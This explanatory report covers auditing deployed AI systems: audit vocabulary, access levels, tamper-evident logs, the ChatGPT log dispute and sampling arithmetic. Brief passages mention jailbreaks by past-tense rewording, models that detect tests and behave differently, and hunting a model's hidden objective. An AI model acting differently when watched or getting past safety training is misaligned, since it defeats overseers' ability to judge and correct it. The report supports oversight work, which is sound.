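# Auditing AI systems after deployment: how cases are chosen and how auditors stay independent

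## What a post-deployment audit examines

A post-deployment audit examines whether an AI system met a stated standard after people began to use it. The system may be a chatbot, a program that scores loan applications, or an agent that moves money on its user's behalf. The standard may be a law, a contract or the company's own published policy. The auditor gathers records of what the system did, compares them with the standard and reports the result. The practice borrows from financial auditing, which took its modern form after a British law of 1844 required company directors to give investors audited accounts.

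Most of the vocabulary comes from other kinds of audit and is defined in *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Audit criteria are the requirements that an auditor applies. Evidence is records, statements of fact and other information that is relevant to the criteria and can be verified. A finding is the result of comparing evidence with the criteria, and the conclusion is the overall result after the auditor has considered every finding. Suppose a company's policy requires its chatbot to give a helpline number to any user who mentions suicide. The policy is the criterion, a stored conversation is evidence, and "the chatbot gave no number in this conversation" is a finding. The conclusion is whether the chatbot complies with the policy overall. ISO expects auditors to work from samples because they have limited time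 and money, and it says that the confidence a conclusion deserves depends on how well they sampled.

An auditor reviews cases, each of which is a single conversation, agent run or automated decision. A case that breaches the standard is a failure.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Companies that develop AI models already test them before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes these tests as valuable but limited, because developers mostly run them in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use. A model can also respond differently to the same input, so a model that answers correctly in a test may answer the same question incorrectly later.

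Real users phrase requests in ways that testers did not think of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes how researchers got past models' safety training by rewording harmful requests, for instance by putting them in the past tense. More broadly, it concludes that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict real-world behaviour. According to the report's press release (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*), some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, in which case a good test result may show only how the model behaves in tests.

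Auditors also examine what changes after release. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, list several sources of change: the system's input data shift, users adapt to its answers, and people find unplanned uses. Their example of an unplanned use is Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, which users steered into posting abuse. Developers also alter the model and the software around it. For these reasons, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

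Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare failures if it is too small. If an assistant fails in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a test of 5,000 typical conversations will probably contain no failures. Once deployed, an assistant with that failure rate would fail in about 1,000 conversations a month if it handled 10 million.

### Monitoring, evaluation, audit and incident investigation

People often confuse the terms for different ways of examining AI systems in use. Monitoring is repeated or continuous measurement, usually by the developer or the organisation that uses the system. Evaluation is broader, and Brundage and colleagues use the term for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the company behind it. An audit may include both, but it must also reach a verdict against a standard. An incident investigation starts from a known harm and traces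 its cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) add in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that the investigation's findings must hold up if challenged in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute.

For the assistant above, counting refused requests each day is monitoring, and scoring its answers to 500 medical questions is evaluation. Selecting conversations from the last quarter and judging them against the company's policy on medical advice is an audit. Finding out why the assistant told one patient to double a dose is an incident investigation.

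Sources differ on when auditing happens. Dehghantanha and Homayoun place it before deployment, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) allows for both prospective audits and retrospective ones, which look at past behaviour. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and Rao and colleagues record the question as open.

The standard is the best place to draw the line, because the same records can support opposite verdicts under different standards. Vadlamani and colleagues recount the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found a higher rate of false positives, people wrongly marked as likely to reoffend, among Black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score carried about the same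 likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Researchers later checked the data with an auditing tool and upheld both claims, each under its own definition of fairness. More data would not have settled the dispute unless somebody first chose a definition.

### Who audits, and what the auditor can see

ISO sorts audits by who conducts them. An organisation carries out a first-party audit on itself, or has someone do it on its behalf. A party with an interest in the organisation, such as a customer, carries out a second-party audit. An independent body carries out a third-party audit, such as a certification or regulatory audit.

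Writers on AI define audit terms differently, which matters most when a developer hires an outside firm to audit its product, the most common arrangement. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) defines that firm as a second party because it has a contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* would call it an "external" auditor and reserve "third-party" for auditors the developer did not hire. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that some people would call the firm a third party, but that payment by the developer may disqualify it as external oversight. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" for independent auditors generally and treat such payment as a risk to manage. Readers of a published report therefore cannot tell from the label "third-party audit" who chose the auditor or who paid.

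Auditors also differ in what they can see, which is usually described as black-box, grey-box or white-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun explain these terms with an invented case in which a financial advice firm uses an AI agent built on another company's model. Over several weeks, the agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorised transaction.

An outside regulator has black-box access, meaning it sees only the system's inputs and outputs. It has to infer the cause by probing the system or building a model that imitates it, so its conclusions are the least certain. The advice firm has grey-box access. It can read the logs, the agent's instructions, the documents the agent looked up and the record of its actions, and it can replay parts of the episode, but it cannot inspect the model's internals. The model's developer has white-box access, which includes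 the training data and the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Only the developer can check whether someone tampered with the data used to fine-tune the model.

The boundaries between types of access are loose. Brundage and colleagues count a model's written reasoning steps as grey-box material, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sometimes includes them in black-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) add "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, deployment details and internal test results. They found that audits of leading systems had relied mainly on black-box access, and Brundage and colleagues describe it as still typical of third-party evaluations in 2026.

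To audit a system's past behaviour, an auditor needs the log, the stored record of what the system received, produced and did. Access to the model's weights can help to show what the model is capable of doing, but the weights do not record which outputs a particular user received. Black-box access, which only lets an auditor put new questions to the system, does not provide the log either.

### What NIST found about monitoring

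The broadest survey of how organisations monitor AI systems in use is NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues that NIST published in March 2026. The team began with 23 papers and drafted categories, partly by asking three language models to sort the abstracts. In April and May 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops: one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside experts, and one for 157 people from companies, universities and testing organisations. The reading list grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. The organisers worked from notes rather than recordings. The report is therefore good evidence of which problems practitioners met in early 2025, but it doesn't reliably show how common each was.

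The authors arrived at six categories of monitoring, each with a guiding question:

- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- Operations: is the service consistent across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: is the system transparent to the people who use it, and are its outputs of high quality?
- Security: can it withstand attacks and misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
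- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

Vadlamani and colleagues reuse these categories, with small changes, as a list of things to audit. Of the six, compliance is closest to what people usually mean by an audit, but it was one of the two that received the least attention in both the workshops and the papers.

The main finding on methods is that trusted guidelines and standards are missing. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, how to monitor it, and how to respond to an anomaly. They asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and how large a departure from one should trigger a review. Public AI incident databases use different criteria, so their counts are hard to compare.

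The findings on visibility matter more directly to auditors, because no single party sees the whole system. A developer may not know how a client firm uses its model unless the firm monitors that use and reports back, and the client cannot see inside the model. A company may also be unable to share activity logs, either because they contain personal data that it cannot legally share without consent or because it has promised confidentiality to business customers. Rao and colleagues also cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

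### From a conversation to a report

An audit can be divided into seven stages: use, logging, case selection, judgement, comparison with a baseline, finding and report. An outside auditor can usually act freely in only two of them, judgement and finding. One conversation with the assistant that handles 10 million a month illustrates why. A parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a child, and the assistant replies with an adult dose.

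The first link is use. The parent controls the question, and the developer controls the model and its standing instructions. The log belongs to whoever runs the service, who decides what to store and for how long. That is the developer if the parent used the developer's own app, or the client firm if the assistant is part of that firm's product. A conversation missing from the log is unavailable at every later link.

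Next, someone has to select which conversations to read. The operator usually runs the search, even when the auditor has specified it, because the operator holds the data and has to protect its users' privacy. Even an honest operator can lose the painkiller conversation at this step, for example by leaving out all conversations that mention health. That would remove it from the sampling frame, the list of cases that auditors can choose from.

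If the conversation reaches a reviewer, the reviewer judges it against the standard. The reviewer may work for the auditor or the developer, or may be another AI model. The auditor generally controls this step but often applies a standard the developer wrote. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria instead of checking the ones the company picked.

The auditor may then ask whether wrong doses have become more frequent. This requires a baseline, which is a record of past or expected behaviour. The developer usually controls the baseline because it keeps the old logs and knows when it changed the model. The auditor decides what to conclude, although Brundage and colleagues would first give the company a structured chance to correct factual errors. The auditor also writes the report, but developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication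 of assessments that draw on non-public information, usually through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Paying for the audit can add to the developer's influence.

Auditors measure prevalence, the share of all cases that are failures. For the same assistant, it is 1 in 10,000. That figure is an assumption, but the auditor of a real product has to estimate it. Prevalence also depends on the standard, so a stricter rule on medical advice would raise it even if the assistant stayed the same.

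Sensitivity is the share of failures that a reviewer or an automated monitor catches. If 10 million conversations contain 1,000 failures, a monitor that checks them all with 90% sensitivity catches 900 failures and misses 100.

Specificity is the share of acceptable cases that the monitor correctly passes. The assistant has 9,999,000 acceptable conversations a month, so a monitor with 99% specificity wrongly marks 99,990 of them. It also marks 900 real failures, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the 100,890 marked conversations are failures. At 99.99% specificity, the wrong marks drop to about 1,000, and nearly half of the marked conversations are real failures. When failures are this rare, a small change in specificity determines whether a person can read every conversation the monitor marks.

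To measure sensitivity or specificity, an auditor needs conversations whose correct verdict is already known. Participants in NIST's workshops listed the lack of good collections of this kind among the barriers they faced.

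## What is logged, and how an auditor can check the log

To judge the painkiller conversation, an auditor needs a log that contains the parent's question, the assistant's answer and enough detail to tell apart the possible causes of the wrong dose. The dose may have come from the model itself, the operator's standing instructions or a web page that the assistant looked up. It may also have got through because somebody had switched off a safety filter that day.

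### What a usable log contains

| Item | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Input | The exact question, any attached files and the earlier turns of the conversation |
| Output | The answer that reached the user, and any text that a filter removed from it |
| System prompt | The operator's standing instructions to the model |
| Tool calls | Each search, database query, email or payment, with its details and its result |
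| Reasoning text, where the operator keeps it | The steps that the model wrote before it answered |
| Versions | The model, safety filters and tool definitions in use at that moment |
| Settings | Adjustable values, such as how much randomness the model uses in choosing words |
| Time and identifiers | When each step happened, and a code that links it to records in other systems |

To audit an agent, an auditor often needs the details of each tool call. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that a person approves every external email. To check this, an auditor has to know who received each email and which file went with it. An internet standards draft of September 2026 lists seven minimum audit fields for agents, which include the action the agent requested but not the recipient, so a log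 could satisfy the draft without letting an auditor check the firm's statement.

Zhao also wants each record to identify the controls around the model, such as the step at which a person must approve an action. A configuration file can't replace such a record. An auditor could learn from the invented firm's file that the agent was able to email any address, but not whether it emailed anyone in March.

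### Why parts of the log are missing

Operators often have good reasons not to keep everything. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles, and privacy laws in many countries let them have such data erased. ChatGPT users can delete a conversation or choose a "Temporary Chat" that OpenAI does not keep for long. The News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers suing OpenAI, say the company holds its logs in searchable tables for about 30 days and then deletes them or compresses them for storage. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reports that OpenAI also kept outputs from its API, which other companies' software uses to access the model, for 30 days. Some business customers sign no-retention contracts, under which the developer stores nothing after sending the answer, so only the customer can have a log of those conversations.

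Other records are split among several companies. If the assistant is part of a pharmacy's app, the pharmacy may hold the system prompt and the user's identity, while the developer holds the model version and the reasoning text. A third company may hold the record of a web search. An auditor can match these records only if they share an identifier. Participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues also raised the problem of employees who use AI services for work on their personal accounts, a gap that no company's log can fill.

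Software can also lose records by accident. An agent's log usually comes from its harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, rejects a reply if the model requests several tool calls at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 runs with one model, and all 19 logs looked complete.

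### Unrecorded, deleted and altered events

An auditor who doubts the log has to consider three faults. The operator's software may never have recorded the painkiller conversation. Somebody may have deleted the record later, perhaps lawfully. Or the record may have been altered, so that it shows a child's dose instead of the adult dose. An invented entry is the same kind of fault as an altered one, since both describe something that did not happen.

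A genuine record can also be incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a service that checked public web addresses for changes and sealed each reading cryptographically. It had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the page, and 74 of those readings stopped at exactly the tool's size limit. The seals were valid, but they covered only what the service had read. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to include whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the record's makers left out and why.

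Careful reading is a poor way to find any of these faults. Dai and colleagues copied 115 logs, altered one place in each copy, and gave the originals and the altered copies to AI models and to people. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. Three people judged each log by majority vote, and they flagged 37% of the altered logs.

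### How a hash chain works

Cryptography offers a better defence against deletion and alteration. It relies on a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short code called a hash. Changing a single character of the record changes the hash, and if the function is sound, nobody can feasibly find two records with the same hash.

Suppose the assistant's log has four records. R1 is a question about train times, R2 is the painkiller conversation, R3 is a recipe and R4 is a translation. The logging software computes a hash for each record from three things: the previous hash, the record's number and the record itself. Writing H for the hash function, the chain is:

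```
h1 = H(start, 1, R1)
h2 = H(h1,    2, R2)
h3 = H(h2,    3, R3)
h4 = H(h3,    4, R4)
```

To verify the log, an auditor starts at the top, recomputes each hash and compares it with the stored one. If the operator has changed the dose in R2, the recomputed hash will not match h2. The operator could replace h2 as well, but h3 depends on h2 and h4 depends on h3, so the operator would have to replace all three to hide the edit.

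An operator who controls the whole log can rewrite the chain in a fraction of a second, and the new chain will verify. The auditor can detect the rewrite only if somebody outside the operator's control already holds a copy of the original h4. The permission system for agents described in *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore makes the latest hash available so that it can be copied to an outside store that nobody can overwrite. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that when an operator keeps its logs entirely within its own systems, auditors still have to trust the operator.

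Deletion leaves similar traces. Without R2, the numbers jump from 1 to 3, and h3 no longer follows from h1. If the operator renumbers the records to close the gap, the final hash changes. Removing the newest record is harder to detect, because R1 to R3 still form a valid chain without R4 and h4. The auditor also needs an outside copy of h4 to detect this.

Such a chain can be compatible with privacy law. *aiAuthZ* describes a design in which the hashes cover a digest of each record's content, so the operator can erase the content and the chain still verifies. Each erasure is recorded as a new entry. An auditor could no longer read the parent's question, but could see how many records the operator had erased and when.

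### How a Merkle tree works

A chain is slow to check if the auditor wants only a few records from a log of millions. A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs. For the same four records:

```
L1 = H(R1)   L2 = H(R2)   L3 = H(R3)   L4 = H(R4)
A  = H(L1, L2)            B  = H(L3, L4)
root = H(A, B)
```

The operator gives the root to an outsider at the end of the day. Later the auditor asks for R2, and the operator supplies it with L1 and B. The auditor hashes R2 to get L2, combines L1 and L2 to get A, and combines A and B to get a root. If this matches the root the outsider holds, R2 is the record the operator committed to that day. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three users' conversations.

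Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of 10 million conversations contains about 24 hashes. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which the proof for a log of 80 million events is 3 kilobytes.

The tree also lets an auditor check that a growing log still contains its old records. Suppose four more records arrive and the operator combines their hashes into a value C. The new root should be the hash of the old root and C. The auditor already has the old root, so the operator needs to supply only C. If anyone has changed or removed one of the first four records, the auditor's result will not match the new root.

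These methods predate current AI systems. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked hashes to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. It credits Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that identify websites, with bringing Merkle trees into use across the internet.

### What neither method can detect

Suppose the software crashed before it recorded the painkiller conversation. It would log the train times, the recipe and the translation as records 1, 2 and 3. The chain and the tree would both verify, because they protect only what the software wrote down. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a sealed log for agents and states that the system is not designed to guarantee completeness.

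Dai and colleagues tested a hash chain by adding it to a programming agent's log and making the agent's harness write false records during each run. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never written. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs. They also inspected 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

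Zhao proves that better seals cannot reveal an action that was left out of the log. Suppose a firm's agent sends two emails in a month, both with a person's approval. In a second case, it sends the same two emails and a third without approval, and leaves the third out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads nothing else must reach the same verdict in both. The verdict "a person approved every email" would be wrong in the second case, so the auditor cannot safely give it in either.

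Proving the firm wrong is much easier than proving it right. An auditor needs only one email that certainly came from the agent and has no approval in a complete list of approvals. Without a complete list, a missing approval may mean only that somebody lost the paperwork. If the list has been lost, Zhao would have the auditor report that the question cannot be decided and record the loss as a separate failing.

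### How to look for missing events

To find events that were never logged, an auditor has to compare the log with something outside it. The easiest check uses sequence numbers, but it works only if the system assigns them early enough. A conversation lost before the logging software numbers it leaves no gap in the sequence, so the server that receives the parent's message has to number it on arrival for a later crash to leave a visible gap. An operator who controls that server can still hide a conversation by not giving it a number.

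Bills are harder for the operator to adjust, because customers keep copies and object to overcharging. Developers usually charge business customers by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Suppose a customer's invoice for March shows 50 million tokens, but its conversations in the log add up to only 49.2 million. At 2,000 tokens a conversation, the gap equals about 400 conversations. It may have a harmless explanation, since some developers bill for reasoning text that they do not store, and failed requests can appear in one total but not the other. The method is also too coarse to detect a single missing conversation unless the two totals normally match exactly. A painkiller conversation of 300 tokens would be 0.0006% of that invoice. The method also cannot be used for free services, because their users receive no invoices.

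A copy kept by someone else is stronger evidence. In Zhao's invented case, another team runs the mail gateway that handles all outgoing email. The gateway lists four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log lists three, even though the log's signature and hash chain are valid. The auditor now knows about a fourth email but not yet who sent it, because people at the firm could use the same account.

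Dai and colleagues built such a copy for programming agents. Their software recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, every process the agent started, and every file that changed. They then compared this second record with the harness's log in both directions. In the most careful test, with every rule fixed before the runs began, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs under the exemptions the team had named beforehand. These results come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so it is not known how well the method would work on weeks of customer service.

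The person who runs the second recorder could tamper with it too. For the 84 runs, the team therefore retrieved the model company's own copies of all 708 calls to the model, and every one matched. When a client firm builds its product on another company's model, an auditor could compare the two companies' logs in the same way. A chatbot that a developer runs on its own servers has no second log to compare, unless an outsider keeps one. A second copy also creates a second privacy risk, so Zhao would limit it to the fields the audit needs.

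An auditor can also check the log against conversations it has held itself. Using ordinary accounts, the auditor asks the assistant a few hundred questions over a month, saves each answer, and later looks for those conversations in the log. If the log loses 1% of conversations at random, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 test conversations will be missing. The auditor can also detect altered entries by comparing them with the saved answers.

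The operator should hand over the month's Merkle root before the auditor reveals which conversations to look for. Otherwise the operator could first add any that are missing. The auditor's questions should also resemble those of real users. If the operator's software drops only conversations about health, an auditor who asks 300 questions about recipes will find them all in the log and miss the problem.

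### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A general chatbot or agent is covered only if its use, or the product it is part of, falls into one of these categories.

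Under Article 12, developers, which the Act calls "providers", must build such systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and support post-market monitoring, the collection of data on a product already in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from a distance. These include the start and end of each use, the database searched and the people who verified a match. The developer of a loan-scoring system has much more freedom to decide what counts as a relevant event. Zhao objects that the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them.

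Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of organisations that use the systems. Other laws, especially on data protection, can override both periods. Six months is short for an annual audit, because an auditor who arrives in January to examine the previous year may find that the operator has lawfully deleted all logs from before July.

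The logging duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and in August 2027 for Annex I products, but an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed them. According to Zhao, Article 12 now takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for the Annex I products. The duties to retain these systems' logs follow the same timetable.

### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

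The longest public dispute over an AI company's logs comes from a copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI in December 2023. Other publishers sued later. They all wanted to know how often ChatGPT's answers had reproduced their articles, and the evidence was in OpenAI's logs.

In January 2025 the publishers complained to the court that OpenAI was deleting conversations. The judge first refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not commit to doing so. In an *Order* of 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang (2025) told the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law called for deletion.

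OpenAI (2025) protested the next day that the order would make it disregard "legal, contractual, regulatory, and ethical commitments" to hundreds of millions of people, and to businesses and governments. In a further *Order*, Wang declined to reconsider. District Judge Sidney Stein left the duty in place in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it was permissible to infer that some users would delete conversations because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Auditors face the same difficulty, since deleted conversations may differ from the ones that remain. In October 2025 the court ended the general duty to preserve new conversations, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

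The publishers also asked OpenAI to hand over 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, but eventually accepted its offer of 20 million as a first step. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes the sample as random. However well OpenAI drew it, the sample could show nothing about API customers or users of the business and education versions of ChatGPT, because it left them out.

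In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million conversations itself and produce only those that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce them all, with personal details removed. In its objection, OpenAI (2025) called this one of the largest court-ordered transfers of private information ever. It added that, by the publishers' own account, at most 0.006% of the conversations, or about 1,200, might support their claim.

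Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) sets out his reasoning. He considered conversations that contained none of the publishers' work relevant because they could help show whether ChatGPT competes with news sites. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but found the protection adequate, because the sample was a small part of the whole, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a court order restricted who could see the material. Users had also given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

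By then OpenAI had delivered the sample, but an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in it, over a thousand per conversation, and Wang called it unusable. OpenAI supplied a less redacted version later in January. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

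In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order, and that it replaced more than a million conversations in the sample because the originals were gone and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They also allege that it had destroyed almost all of its API logs, and that it told the court it could not search its conversations when it could all along. By their count, the dispute had taken at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings. An auditor working under a contract would have had no court order to rely on.

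OpenAI denies wrongdoing. *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who described "blatantly false allegations" and an attempt to invade users' privacy. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that on 14 August the company urged the court to reject the sanctions request, arguing that it had not violated the preservation order or misrepresented its ability to search.

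## Drawing cases at random, and what the sample can prove

Even with a complete log, an auditor cannot read all 10 million conversations the assistant has in a month. At two minutes each, reading them would take one person more than 160 years of full-time work. The auditor therefore reads a sample, and how they draw it determines what it can show about the rest.

### Why the auditor must know the chance of selection

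Suppose the auditor reads 500 conversations that users complained about and finds 100 failures. That 20% overstates the failure rate across all conversations, because people complain mostly when something has gone wrong. The auditor can't correct the figure, because nobody knows how often a failure leads to a complaint. The parent who received the adult dose, for example, may never have noticed the mistake. The 100 failures could come from a month with 1,000 failures, if one in ten drew a complaint, or from a month with 100,000, if one in a thousand did.

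Random selection avoids this problem because the auditor sets the chance of selection. If the auditor draws 10,000 conversations from 10 million, each with the same 1 in 1,000 chance, every failure in the sample represents about 1,000 failures in the log. The chances may differ between conversations, provided the auditor knows them, weights the results to match and gives every conversation some chance of selection.

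An auditor who scrolls through the log and picks whatever comes up, or who takes the first 10,000 conversations on the server, is not drawing at random in this sense. *Doing Audits Right* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) classifies taking whatever is easiest to reach as convenience sampling. The auditor doesn't know what chance each conversation had of being picked, so the result describes only the conversations in the sample.

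### The chance of finding a failure

Write p for the prevalence and n for the number of conversations drawn. A single random conversation is acceptable with probability 1 − p. All n are acceptable with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so:

```
chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

At a prevalence p of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 5,000 conversations has a 39% chance of containing at least one failure, and a sample of 10,000 has a 63% chance. To raise the chance to 95%, the auditor sets (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solves for the sample size n, which gives 29,956 conversations, or about 1,000 hours of reading.

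The size of the log hardly matters, so a sample of 30,000 conversations would also be enough for a log of 10 billion. The formula assumes that the auditor could draw the same conversation twice, but this makes no practical difference when the sample is a small share of the log.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. A reviewer who recognises 90% of failures would need to read about 33,300 conversations for the same chance of catching one.

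Finding a failure takes a much smaller sample than measuring how common failures are. If 1 in 10,000 cases fails, a sample of 30,000 would contain three failures on average. If the auditor found exactly three, the standard 95% confidence interval for the prevalence would run from about 1 in 48,000 to 1 in 3,400. Three failures are enough to show that the problem exists, but that interval is too wide to show whether the prevalence has doubled since last year.

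### What a clean sample shows

Suppose instead that the auditor reads 3,000 conversations and finds no failures. The system may still fail in some conversations. If it fails in 1 of every 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 will contain no failures 74% of the time.

A clean sample does limit how high the prevalence can plausibly be. The auditor looks for the prevalence at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

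```
(1 − p)^n     = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
```

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n random cases contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on prevalence is about 3/n.

If an auditor finds no failures in 3,000 conversations, the bound is 0.1%, so prevalence is probably below 1 in 1,000. "Probably" here means that if prevalence were higher, fewer than 5% of such samples would contain no failures. Yet 0.1% of 10 million conversations is 10,000 failures a month, ten times as many as the assistant actually has. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need 30,000 conversations with no failures.

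An auditor who wants 99% confidence replaces the 3 in 3/n with 4.6. The bound also rises with each failure found. At 95% confidence, it is about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two, so one failure in 3,000 conversations would put the bound at about 0.16%.

### Common faults and rare ones

Small samples work well when the fault is common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes audits for AI companies whose research is now largely written by AI. An auditor would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the staff responsible for it. The work would fail if nobody on the team could explain an important part of it without help from an AI.

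They calculated how many audits it would take to find at least one failure. The first three rows of this table are theirs, and the last two follow from the same formula.

| Failure rate | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 23,025 | 46,050 |

If staff no longer understand 25% of the work, 17 audits per quarter have a 99% chance of finding at least one example. Bodkin and colleagues, who assume random selection and independent failures, are worried about a general loss of understanding across a company, which a sample of this size would probably detect. They say that at lower failure rates, auditors would have to rely on signs of risk to catch problems early.

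Even in this setting, seventeen audits without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16%, so a clean result proves less than a reader might infer from the 99%.

Wrong doses from the assistant belong in the bottom row. A random sample of seventeen conversations would have a 0.17% chance of including one. An auditor can learn whether the assistant is usually polite from a few dozen conversations, but they give almost no evidence about dangerous medical advice.

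### What breaks the arithmetic

The formulas treat each conversation as a separate draw from the whole month. Suppose the operator finds it easier to pull up whole accounts, so the auditor draws 100 users at random and reads 30 conversations from each. The sample still has 3,000 conversations, but those from the same user are not independent. A user who writes in a language the assistant handles badly may get bad answers every time, while most users get none.

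Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases per user and r measures how alike one user's cases are, from 0 (no more alike than cases from different users) to 1 (identical). If r is 0.1, the 3,000 conversations are equivalent to about 770 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean result rises from 0.1% to about 0.4%. If r is 1, they are equivalent to 100, and the bound is 3%. Drawing single conversations from the full list avoids the problem, even if some users appear more than once.

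Failures can also come in bursts. Suppose a faulty update causes all 1,000 of the month's failures on one day. An auditor who draws 30,000 conversations at random from the whole month still has a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if the auditor picks a day at random and draws all 30,000 from that day, the chance falls to 1 in 30, because the other 29 days had no failures. The monthly average would also not show that about 1 in 330 conversations failed on the day of the update.

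Even a small gap in the sampling frame can greatly raise the upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose 1% of conversations never reached the log, and the auditor reads 3,000 of the rest and finds no failures. The 0.1% bound applies only to logged conversations. Every missing conversation could have been a failure, so the bound for the whole service is 1.1%, eleven times as high.

Sampling frames also shrink over time. Sekwenz and colleagues cite a study of Twitter by Pfeffer and others, who found that about 2% of posts became unavailable each month over the first year and a half. Sekwenz and colleagues also distinguish samples taken before a platform moderates its content from samples taken afterwards, which omit everything the platform removed. The assistant's auditor has the same choice, and can sample the answers that reached users to measure how much harm got through, or the answers recorded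 before the safety filter to see how the model itself behaves.

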